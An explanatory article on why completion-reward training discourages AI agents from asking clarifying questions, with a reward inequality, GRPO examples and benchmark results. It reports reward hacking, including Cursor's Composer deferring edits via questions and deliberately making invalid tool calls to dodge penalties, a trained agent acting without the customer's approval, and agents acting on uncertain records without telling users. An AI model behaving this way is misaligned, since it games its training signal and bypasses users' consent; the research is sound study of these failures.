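# Training AI agents to ask clarifying questions: completion rewards, simulated users and unnecessary confirmation

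## Training episodes, rewards and incomplete requests

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands. People often leave something out of their requests, and the agent can then ask the user a clarifying question before it continues. But developers commonly train agents on tasks where nobody is there to answer, and score them on whether they finish. Research on training agents to ask questions covers the effects of this setup and ways to include a user who answers.

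Suppose a small online shop has a web page, called the report, that lists orders and adds up their value. An employee asks a coding agent to "add a date filter to the report". The shop's database stores two dates for each order, the day the customer placed it and the day the payment arrived, and the request could refer to either. Filtering for March by order date gives a different list and total than filtering by payment date. An accountant would probably mean the payment date, and a sales manager the order date.

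The agent can guess, building the filter on the order date and reporting that the work is done. It can look in the project, where a heading such as "Payments received" above the table might show which date the user means. It can ask which date to use. Or it can build the filter on the payment date and state that assumption in its reply, so that the user can object. Some models cover several readings at once. When a user in *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking anything.

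Models differ in how they handle underspecified requests. Song and colleagues ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and had a separate language model label the behaviour. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in about 84% of the cases checked. Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing details without asking or stating an assumption, whereas the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions. It is hard to tell from a silent choice whether the model noticed the ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' replies to vague research queries into questions, stated assumptions and replies with no sign of having recognised the ambiguity, so the last group can include replies from models that noticed it but didn't mention it.

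Stating an assumption protects the user only if the user learns of it while the work can still be undone. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. The search tool showed one matching reservation but indicated that two existed. In one version, the agents could restore whatever they had cancelled, so cancelling first and mentioning the other reservation afterwards was defensible. Twelve of the thirteen agents tested on that version acted, and eleven of those twelve told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

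### The agent's loop

In a coding agent, an ordinary program calls the language model repeatedly. Each time, the model receives the user's request and a record of everything since, and produces either a tool call, such as a command that searches the project for the word "report", or a message to the user. The program runs the tool call, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this continues until the model writes a message instead of a tool call. That message may be a follow-up question as well as an answer, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

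Other designs let the model question the user through a tool. The experiments in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models a tool named ask_user, which took a question and returned the user's answer. In both designs, asking is an action the model can take, and training can make it more or less frequent, just as it can for running a test or opening a file.

### What only the user knows, what the project can reveal, and what needs consent

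Researchers define incomplete requests in different ways. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a request as underspecified when it lacks information an expert would need to create a successful solution. It is more useful for an agent to treat a request as underspecified whenever it leaves out something the agent needs to do what the user wants, and then to work out where to find that information.

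Some of the missing information is known only to the user. If nothing in the shop's project hints at which date the report should use, reading more files will not help, because the answer depends on what the user means to do with the report. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, uses the label "ask-only" for details that the user's past activity does not contain, such as the circumstances of the present occasion. A **clarifying question** asks the user for information missing from the request, for example, "Should the filter use the order date or the payment date?"

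*LHAW* (2026), which deliberately removes information from long tasks, distinguishes missing goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on the ways agents failed on 33 office-style tasks. For the date filter, the choice of date belongs to the goal, and the accountants' practice of closing their books by payment date is context. *RealSWE* (2026) found that the most important thing for users to include is the desired behaviour when they report a bug, and their motivation when they request a new feature. A little context can make an explicit instruction unnecessary. "Add a date filter to the report, for the tax return" would have largely answered the shop's question.

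Other missing details are in the project, such as which file draws the report, which calendar widget the other pages use and how the shop writes its dates. If the agent asks about these, the user has to look up what the agent could have read itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separate "informational" details, about the expected behaviour or the nature of an error, from "navigational" details, the locations of the files to change, which an agent can find from the code. In their tests, the weaker models Llama 3.1 70B and Deepseek-v2 got file locations from the user on about 30% of the issues, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 12%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes got the locations from the user and then searched the code for them anyway.

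Whether an agent can find a piece of information itself or must ask the user depends on its tools. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent look a matter up when a read-only call can settle it, and ask the user when none can. They then varied what the search tool showed when two records fitted the request. When the tool listed both, only 6 of 36 earlier models went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it listed one and included the other only in a count of matches, 23 did, although a further search would have brought up the second record. The newest models in the study, from the Claude and GPT families, opened the second record every time and then did not go ahead. But when the search returned one record and gave no sign of another, those same models went ahead in 93 to 100% of runs. If the tools hide the ambiguity, further searching won't reveal it, and the agent has no particular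 reason to ask.

An agent can know what to do and still need the user's consent. Suppose the payment-date filter is slow, and the agent finds that an index on the shop's live database would fix it but block new orders for a few minutes. A **confirmation request** asks the user to approve an action the agent has already worked out. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that the request name the exact action and its key details, since a bare "are you sure?" leaves the user clicking through a vague warning. Sometimes the user says in advance when the agent should ask. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, includes a user who wants to be consulted before a purchase if the price has gone up.

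Answering a clarifying question does not count as consent to the action. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that must ask why a customer wants to cancel an order. The reason fills in a field on the form, but the agent must still show the customer the exact cancellation and get a separate approval, which lapses if the action changes. Likewise, a user who answers "use the payment date" has not given permission to access the live database.

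Clarifying questions and confirmation requests are easy to confuse in practice because both often go through one channel. In the robot-control software of *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the agent uses a single tool, which asks and waits for a reply, to choose between similar-looking objects, confirm borderline actions and get permission to touch something personal. This matters a good deal when counting how often an agent "asks", because the reply to a clarifying question changes what the agent builds, while the reply to a confirmation request usually approves or stops a finished plan. An agent could ask for approval at every step without ever finding out which date the user meant.

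### From search queries to long-running work

Research on clarifying questions began before coding agents, in information retrieval (the study of search engines) and in work on dialogue systems. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a paper on proactive agents, cites Aliannejadi and colleagues' *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) alongside later work that teaches language models to ask. Linguists studied the underlying problem even earlier. Zhao and colleagues draw on a 1989 account by Clark and Schaefer in which the parties to a conversation need evidence that they have understood each other.

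When a search engine misreads a query, the user sees the wrong results and tries again, but an agent that misreads a request keeps working from the mistake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how an unverified assumption at the second step becomes the basis for every later step, and some of those steps, such as sending a message or making a payment, cannot be undone. Agents are also working unsupervised for longer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that the coding agent's longest sessions lasted more than forty minutes, and Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents on hard technical tasks, allows eight hours per task. The Decoder reported from the same Anthropic study that on complex tasks Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

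### Episodes and completion rewards

An **episode** is one complete attempt at a task in training, from the request to the final score. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a coding episode begins with a bug description (an issue) and a particular version of a software project. It ends when the model prints a fixed line to submit its work, and a hidden grader then checks the result.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for training coding agents. The agent receives an issue and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment containing the project. It alternates between generating text and running commands or editing files until it stops. The training program then extracts the changes as a patch, applies the patch in a fresh sandbox, runs the tests there and returns the result as the reward. No person or model plays the user at any step. Amazon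 created 3.1 million sandboxes for this process over two weeks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses a simpler set-up, in which the model works only through a command line and checks run when the attempt ends.

The score in these examples is a **completion reward**, given at the end of an episode based on whether the task was done. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines this reward for SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks. The reward is 1 if all the hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the issue and the project but never the tests.

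Such a scheme suits a request that contains everything the agent needs. Chen and colleagues formalize this condition by including in each task's description a set of things that only the user knows. A task is well defined for an agent working alone if that set is empty. Builders of training collections try to meet this condition, and *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* admits only tasks with a complete issue statement. However, some tasks still leave out requirements. Zhang and colleagues audited 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks with two families of language models, which wrote alternative fixes consistent with the issue and ran the tests on them. In 55% of the tasks, the tests rejected a reasonable fix, for instance because they called a function by a name that the issue never gave. The language models themselves judged which fixes were reasonable, so this share is an estimate. On one task, the model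 being trained failed all eight attempts, but it passed seven of eight after the auditors added a sentence stating the missing requirement.

If the date filter were a task of this kind, a developer would already have added a payment-date filter to the shop's software, and tests comparing the March total with payments received in March. The agent would get the seven-word request and a score of 1 or 0.

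### How training turns scores into behaviour

After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers use several methods to adjust its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example transcripts. If the examples show an agent asking which date to use before it writes any code, the model learns to ask at such points, along with everything else the examples contain. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of responses that a person or another model has ranked, and responses like the higher-ranked one become more likely. The result depends on the rankers' preferences, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite evidence that human raters tend to prefer confident, task-completing responses over hedged ones.

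Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The agent attempts the task, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Developers often combine reinforcement learning with imitation. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model that writes software tests first imitates a stronger model's transcripts, then improves by reinforcement learning on eight attempts per issue. Imitation alone may not change a model's habits much. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on another model's transcripts, using supervised training or a form of preference training, much of the original behaviour survived.

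Each sampled run of the agent on a task is a **rollout**, and training usually compares several rollouts of the same task. Most of the coding examples above use group relative policy optimization, or **GRPO**, which compares each rollout's reward with the group average and makes rollouts above the average more likely. *WEAVE* (2026) uses groups of eight. Suppose three of eight attempts at the date filter use the payment date and pass the tests, while the other five use the order date and fail. The average reward is 0.375, so training reinforces the three that passed and discourages the five that failed. If all eight had failed, every reward would equal the average, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

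The three successful rollouts may have found a clue in the project or simply guessed the right column, and this calculation doesn't distinguish between the two. A clarifying question can contribute to a reward only if something in the episode answers it. A **simulated user**, a language model or program that plays the user during training or testing and has information about what the user wants, can provide the answer. Chen and colleagues give theirs a short list of questions and answers, and instruct it to answer any other question with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". For the shop, the list would have one entry, saying that the filter should follow the payment date, which the simulated user would reveal if the agent asked.

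## Why guessing pays when no user can answer

An agent that has to build the shop's date filter can guess which date the user means, or it can ask. Four quantities determine which choice earns the higher score on average. Let *p* be the chance that a guess succeeds, *s* the chance of success once the agent has the missing information, and *a* the chance that the user supplies the answer. Normally *s* is below 1, because an agent that has the right date can still write a faulty filter. Let *c* be the score lost by asking. A trainer might subtract a fixed amount for each question, or the question might use up steps that the agent needed for the work.

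A guess earns *p* on average. If the agent asks, the answer arrives with probability *a*, and the agent then succeeds with probability *s*. If no answer arrives, the agent falls back on its guess and earns *p* after all. It pays *c* in both cases, so asking earns, on average,

*as* + (1 − *a*)*p* − *c*

Subtracting the *p* that a guess would have earned leaves *a*(*s* − *p*) − *c*. Asking therefore pays when

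***a*(*s* − *p*) > *c***

The difference *s* − *p* is the **value of information**, the expected improvement in the outcome from an answer, before subtracting the penalty for asking. Multiplying it by *a* accounts for the chance that the answer never comes.

Suppose the agent guesses the right date two times in three, an answer makes success certain, and each question carries a penalty of 0.05. Then *p* is 2/3, *s* is 1, and asking gives a higher expected reward than guessing once *a*, the chance of a reply, exceeds 0.15, so asking is better even if the user replies to only one question in five.

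With no user in the episode, *a* is 0, so the left side of the inequality is also 0 and asking never raises the expected reward, however badly the agent needs the answer. This encourages **under-asking**, which means failing to ask when the answer would be useful enough to justify the question. When the user always answers and questions carry no penalty, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, so the agent gains by asking about any detail that raises its chance of success at all, even from 98% to 98.1%. This reward leaves out the time real users spend reading and replying, so it encourages **over-asking**, which means asking when the answer isn't useful enough to justify the question.

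The inequality assumes that an agent can still guess after its question goes unanswered, but many training set-ups don't allow this. Codex's loop, for instance, ends with the model's first message, and a grader that tested the project at that point would find the old report with no filter. Under those rules asking yields only *as* − *c*, which has to exceed *p*, so in the example *a* would have to exceed about 0.72 instead of 0.15. A tool that always returns some reply therefore makes the threshold for *a* much lower. Even "Please decide it yourself", the stock reply of the simulated user that Chen and colleagues built, lets the agent still guess.

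An agent can also raise *p* by reading the project or running it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents shortened bug reports and no way to ask about them. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing detail by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. Whatever an agent learns this way shrinks *s* − *p*, and a question is worth asking only if the remaining gap outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

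### One training group, with and without a user

GRPO applies this comparison to sampled rollouts. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which a rollout's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Every turn of the rollout receives this credit.

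In an invented example, eight rollouts attempt the date filter. Six guess, and four of those pick the payment date and pass the tests. The other two ask which date to use. If nobody answers, both attempts end there. If a simulated user answers, both succeed, and the trainer deducts 0.05 for each question.

| Rollouts | Reward, no user | Credit, no user | Reward, user answers | Credit, user answers |
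|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 guess the right date | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.62 |
| 2 guess the wrong date | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 2 ask | 0 | −1.00 | 0.95 | +0.50 |
| Average of the 6 guesses | 0.67 | +0.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

Without a user, the group's average reward is 0.5. A question gets the same credit as a filter built on the wrong date, although the shop's accountant would much rather receive the question. Guesses score higher on average, so training makes them more common. With a user, the average reward rises to about 0.74, and the questions now score above it while the guesses, taken together, score below it.

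In the second case, a lucky guess still earns more than a question because it reaches the same result without the deduction, but failed guesses lower the average reward for guessing. If the deduction grew to a third of a point, so that *c* equalled *s* − *p*, questions and guesses would earn the same on average and training would favour neither.

### Deducting points for wrong guesses

Exams that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank also reward guessing, so a candidate who doesn't know should always write something. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), where leaving a blank corresponds to a model admitting that it doesn't know.

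An examiner can fix this by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, and a blank is better once *k* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). For the agent that guesses the date correctly two times in three, the deduction would have to exceed two points.

A large deduction for wrong guesses would not be enough to teach the agent what to ask. If nobody can answer, the deduction makes stopping better than guessing, but a precise question about the date, a vague question and an empty message would all score 0. Training could therefore teach the agent only to give up on the report. An exam candidate has no one to consult, but the agent's question is useful only because of what the user does next. Raters in preference training can also miss this if they judge a question without seeing the exchange it leads to.

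### Questions that the agent never tries

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the agent's rollouts. If an agent asks a question in one rollout out of a hundred, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no questions, so they can't show whether asking would have helped. When the agent does ask in an episode without a user, it gets a low score and learns to ask less often. Once it asks in only one rollout in a thousand, more than 99% of groups contain no questions. Adding a simulated user at that stage would change very little, because the agent would hardly ever speak to it.

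Coding models often ask few questions to begin with. In the experiments of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the models did not question the simulated user unless the prompt explicitly told them to, even when the bug report left out a lot. Requiring them to interact raised the share of issues solved by up to 74% relative to working from the shortened report alone, so for these tasks *s* − *p* was often large. The researchers did not compare the models before and after training, so the low rate of asking may come from completion rewards, the example transcripts or something else.

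GRPO also doesn't reinforce a question if all eight rollouts ask it and succeed, because a group with equal rewards provides no training signal. A bonus for asking can fail for a similar reason. Bao and colleagues added 0.1 to the score whenever a small customer-service agent made a repair move, such as asking for missing information, and trained it for 40 more steps. The bonus gave a different signal from the task score in only 6.6% of groups, and the agent made repair moves no more often than a comparison agent trained without the bonus.

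### A customer's lost "yes"

An appendix of the same paper gives the most direct evidence that a completion reward can change an agent's habit of checking with the user. Bao and colleagues used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer who wants, for example, to return an item. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and a larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, played the customer. At the end of each conversation, the grader compared the shop's database with the correct one and gave 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't.

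The researchers could replace any sentence in the customer's replies with a marker showing that something had been inaudible. They tested the agent before and after reinforcement learning in which every reply arrived intact. When they hid the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. The trained agent went ahead 78% of the time.

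The inequality gives a plausible reason. A customer who asked for a return will usually approve it, so the second confirmation request doesn't change the final database. In that case *s* equals *p*, and asking again only uses up part of a limited conversation. The grader cannot distinguish a return the customer approved from one the agent made without approval. A shop would care about the difference, and so would the owner of the live database in the date-filter example.

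The experiment covers only one model of modest size in one domain, though, and Bao and colleagues do not report how often the trained agent still asked again. It tested a confirmation request under a score that ignored consent, and the user in training always replied, so it gives little direct evidence about clarifying questions in episodes with no user. A simpler explanation may be that the agent learned to act after any reply to its request, since in training that reply was always an approval.

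In a separate training run in the paper, a small agent asked often when its score depended on the answer. The researchers hid about 40% of the customer's sentences and tracked facts such as order numbers, e-mail addresses and zip codes through 5,210 dialogues. The agent asked for a missing fact in 76% of cases. It recovered 94% of the missing facts, mostly because the customer repeated them. This took 1.4 extra turns and caused no measurable loss of reward. In the 2.8% of dialogues where a fact stayed missing, the reward fell by 28.9 points out of 100.

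The inequality roughly predicts this. An agent cannot guess an order number, so *p* is close to 0, and the simulated customer nearly always repeats it. A missing "yes" is easy to guess. The two figures come from agents with different training, so this is not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a completion reward discourages only the checks that don't affect the score.

### A team that stopped searching

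Searching for information resembles asking a user, because each takes a step and helps only through the information it returns. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to answer factual questions by searching a collection of documents. A leader split each question into subtasks, searchers looked up passages and wrote reports, and an answerer gave the final answer. One model, Qwen3-4B, played all the roles.

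In one variant, the searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer matched the reference. The researchers tracked this variant on a fixed set of 1,000 questions.

| Training step | Runs with no search | Runs that gave a final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
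| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between training steps 300 and 400, the team of agents stopped searching but kept writing reports. It made no searches in 20,000 later test runs, yet 99.5% of those runs still contained subtasks and reports, and 99% gave a final answer. The team answered 17.8% of test questions correctly, averaged over seven question sets, compared with 28.6% for the same team without any training.

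Unlike a missing user, the document collection returned passages throughout, and the team scored better while using it. A team that maximised its score would have kept searching, so the inequality does not explain this collapse. The way credit was assigned probably caused it. Sun and colleagues point out that a shared final score gives every searcher in a run the same credit, whether or not the leader used its report, and gives no credit when every run on a question ends the same way. The table also shows that half the runs at step 300 gave no final answer and scored zero. The runs that skipped the search may have looked better only because they finished. That is a guess, since the researchers did not isolate the cause.

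The experiment also covered only one configuration of one small model, and final-answer rewards do not always have this effect. Search-R1, a single agent that also learns from final-answer scores, reached 33.4% in the same comparison. For clarifying questions, the useful part of the result came after step 400. The sample no longer contained any searches, so the score could not reinforce searching, and the team was still not searching 100 steps later.

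### Whether the model notices what is missing

Agents may instead guess because they fail to detect that anything is missing, in which case a better reward would do little by itself. Bao and colleagues tested this on ToolWOZ, a set of tasks in which an agent books restaurants, hotels and trains for a simulated customer. They hid parts of the customer's replies and then asked the model which booking details the customer had not yet provided.

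The 4B models marked 62 to 65% of the missing details as missing, but also 53 to 58% of the details the customer had already given. Their lists therefore barely separated the two, and reinforcement learning did not improve them. The much larger gpt-oss-120b marked 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those it had been given.

Because of a fault in the script that selected the dialogues, 39 of the 150 were labeled as missing a required booking detail when none was missing, and six more had partly wrong labels. The researchers call the result "suggestive" because of these errors and because a model's answer to a direct question about missing details may not reflect what it does in the middle of a task. The gap between 2% and 53% is wide enough that it would probably remain after the labels were corrected, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

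Noticing the missing information was not enough either. The researchers continued the dialogues from the same 150 points under several conditions. Restoring the customer's original words raised the reward by 11 points. Telling the agent which booking fields were still missing recovered only 14% of that improvement. Making the agent ask the customer once to repeat the reply recovered 41%, or 25% on the 105 dialogues whose labels turned out to be correct.

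The rival explanation doesn't fit the case of the lost "yes" well. The untrained 4B agent usually asked again when the approval was inaudible, so it could respond to the gap, but it mostly stopped doing so after training. Larger models also seem able to notice missing information without asking about it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 told complete bug reports from incomplete ones with 89% accuracy when the prompt encouraged it to interact, but it did not ask questions without that encouragement.

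For small models, the two explanations can apply at once. An agent that can't tell which detail it lacks will often ask about the wrong one, and the answer will barely change its chance of success. That keeps *s* close to *p*, so training will discourage questions even when a user answers every one of them. Adding a user to the training environment fixes *a*, but it doesn't help an agent that asks about the wrong detail.

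### Removing incomplete requests from the tasks

The tasks also affect what an agent can learn about asking. In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, agents must resolve real issues from 12 open-source Python projects and pass tests they cannot see. Many of the issues were incomplete. In one, a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and wondered what they were missing. The hidden test required the function to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had worked out in a discussion the agent could not see. A new developer on the project would have asked whether to make the setting work or retire it.

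OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers looked at each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified description and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

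This was a sensible repair for a test of programming skill, since an agent shouldn't lose points for failing to guess the wording of a warning. But it also removed the tasks where a good colleague would have asked. When a request is complete, *s* equals *p*, and a question has a downside and no benefit. An agent that never asks loses nothing on such a benchmark, or in a training collection built by the same rule.

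The cleaned benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, made it possible to study asking under controlled conditions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose it because its issues were complete, then had a language model remove details from them and gave the full text to a simulated user. They didn't use issues that people had originally written incompletely because those had no verified complete version to give the simulated user.

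Some task descriptions still had gaps after OpenAI's filtering. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never gave, such as a function's name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

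Newer models passed some of these tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI concluded that models that had seen the tasks in training were more likely to pass such tests, because they had the extra information needed. Such memory raises *p*. It looks like skill in a benchmark, and in training it would lead to the agent being rewarded for filling gaps without asking. That habit will fail in a private project like the shop's, where there is nothing to remember.

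Other benchmark builders keep the incomplete task and add the missing details to its description as hints, usually taken from the reference solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines how much these hints should reveal, since the agent has to guess if they leave out too much but skips part of the work if they include too much. For one task, a short hint gives a new function's name, file and arguments. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. The paper recommends revealing only the names that the tests and the solution share. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection, this averaged 1.2 names per task, against 17.2 under a scheme modelled on the benchmark's own hints. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 91 of 131 tasks with the shortest selection and 92 to 95 with the longer ones, with one attempt per task.

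A hint like this gives the agent the answer before it asks. The problem persists in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* reports that the company withdrew its recommendation. The agent has no reason to ask a question if builders delete an incomplete task or fill in what is missing, and if they overlook the gap, no one is there to answer.

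### Models that people already use

The experiments on the lost "yes" and the missing searches used models with about four billion parameters. A brief search found no comparable before-and-after measurement for a frontier model, though a developer may have made one without publishing it. Large models in everyday use, such as those in Claude Code, do ask questions. Either completion rewards affect these models less than small ones, or other parts of their training offset the effect, and public evidence doesn't show which.

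The nearest published case from a product shows the opposite failure, a model that asked too many questions. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on the reactions of real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer could lose points for a bad edit but not for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They give no figures for how often the model asked before or after.

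In terms of the inequality, asking a question let the model avoid the penalty for a bad edit. This helped the model whether or not the user's answer was useful, so nothing limited how often it asked. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar trick that involved no questions. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make one deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Once Cursor counted those examples as failures, the trick no longer helped.

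## Measuring whether an agent asks when it should

A falling share of edits alerted Cursor's team that Composer's habits had changed, but it didn't show whether any particular question was worth asking. To judge a question, a tester has to know what the request left out and what the agent would have done without an answer.

The usual test runs an agent on the same task under three conditions. In the *full* condition, the agent gets the complete request, such as "add a date filter to the report, using the payment date". In the *hidden* condition, the tester removes a detail, leaving "add a date filter to the report", and the agent has nobody to ask. In the *interaction* condition, the agent gets the shortened request, but a simulated user who has the complete one answers its questions.

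Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts in the full condition, 60% in the hidden condition and 80% in the interaction condition. The 30-point difference between full and hidden is an estimate of *s* − *p*, the value of information, and is normally the most that questions could recover. A difference of zero would mean either that the agent didn't need the missing detail, perhaps because it found the answer in the project, or that the task was too hard for it even with the detail. The agent's questions recovered the 20 points between hidden and interaction. Success rates alone don't show why it missed the remaining 10. The agent may have asked nothing, asked about the wrong thing, or got the right answer and failed to use it.

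The three conditions also miss over-asking, because an agent that asks five pointless questions before every task can succeed as often as one that asks a single good question. Detecting over-asking requires another condition, in which the agent has the complete request and a user who will answer, so nearly every question is unnecessary.

### Bug reports with the details removed

Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied this design to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They told GPT-4o to summarise each issue so abstractly that a coding agent could not solve it from the summary. The summaries kept, on average, about 18% of the original words. In one, the only detail left was that a method failed on byte input, a kind of raw data, in Python 3. When Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method, the simulated user named it.

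Another instance of GPT-4o simulated the user. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and the locations of the files to change, and it replied "I don't have that information" when the answer was not in this material. In the full condition the agent also received the developers' discussion, so it had more information than the original bug report contained.

The researchers tested six models in OpenHands, an open-source program that runs an agent's loop. The models hardly ever asked questions unprompted, so in the interaction condition the researchers told them in the prompt that the user was holding back details and that they should ask for them in at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder still tended not to ask, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only ask questions.

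| Model | Issues solved after asking | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | 3.5 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 7% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 2.6 |

The success rates in this table combine the paper's separate figures for issues where the user gave the model file locations and issues where the user did not. The paper's text gives lower rates than the table for the two strongest models, 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, so their order is uncertain.

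Every model solved significantly more issues in the interaction condition than in the hidden condition, and significantly fewer than in the full condition. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues after asking as it did with the full report, which implies that it solved about 69% of issues with the full report. The two older Claude models solved up to 80% as many, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 54%. Answers from a cooperative user therefore recovered much of the loss for the stronger models and rather little for the weaker ones.

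Some of the difference comes from how well models use the answers they get. The researchers estimated how much each model learned by comparing the shortened issue with everything the model knew after the exchange. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount, but Sonnet solved far more issues. Qwen 3 Coder learned slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4, but asked roughly 50% more questions. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked about what they could not find, while Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked immediately, sometimes about details that were in the code.

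In a separate experiment, the models could choose whether to ask. Each issue came either in full or shortened, and the researchers recorded whether the model asked anything in its first three turns. A **missed question** here means the model asked nothing about a shortened issue, and an **unneeded question** means it asked about a full one. The neutral prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear. The strong prompt told it that success depended on having every detail and that even minor ambiguities deserved a question.

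| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Unneeded, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Unneeded, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Qwen 3 Coder never asked and Llama nearly always did, yet both classified about half the issues correctly, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer necessary questions and asked fewer unnecessary ones when the prompt pushed it to ask. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly reduced one of these errors while increasing the other, and Deepseek-v2, oddly, asked much less when the prompt encouraged it more.

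The shortened issues were probably easier to recognise as incomplete than the ones people had left incomplete, which the researchers found contained more code, error messages and links. The scoring also counts a missed question whenever an agent doesn't ask about a shortened issue, even if the agent works out the missing detail from the code and fixes the bug.

### Scoring three agents in the shop

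To see the trade-offs, suppose the shop's developer writes 20 requests for changes to its software. Ten, like the date filter, leave out something that only an employee knows, and the other ten need no question. Three agents have equal coding skill. Each completes all the clear requests, guesses right on half of the incomplete ones, and completes any incomplete request once it has an answer. With no user to answer questions, each agent completes 15 of the 20. The agents differ only in when they ask, and each asks at most one question per request.

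| | Seldom asks | Always asks | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the 10 incomplete requests | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Questions on the 10 clear requests | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Missed questions | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Unneeded questions | 0 of 10 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Requests completed, out of 20 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Extra requests completed per question | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

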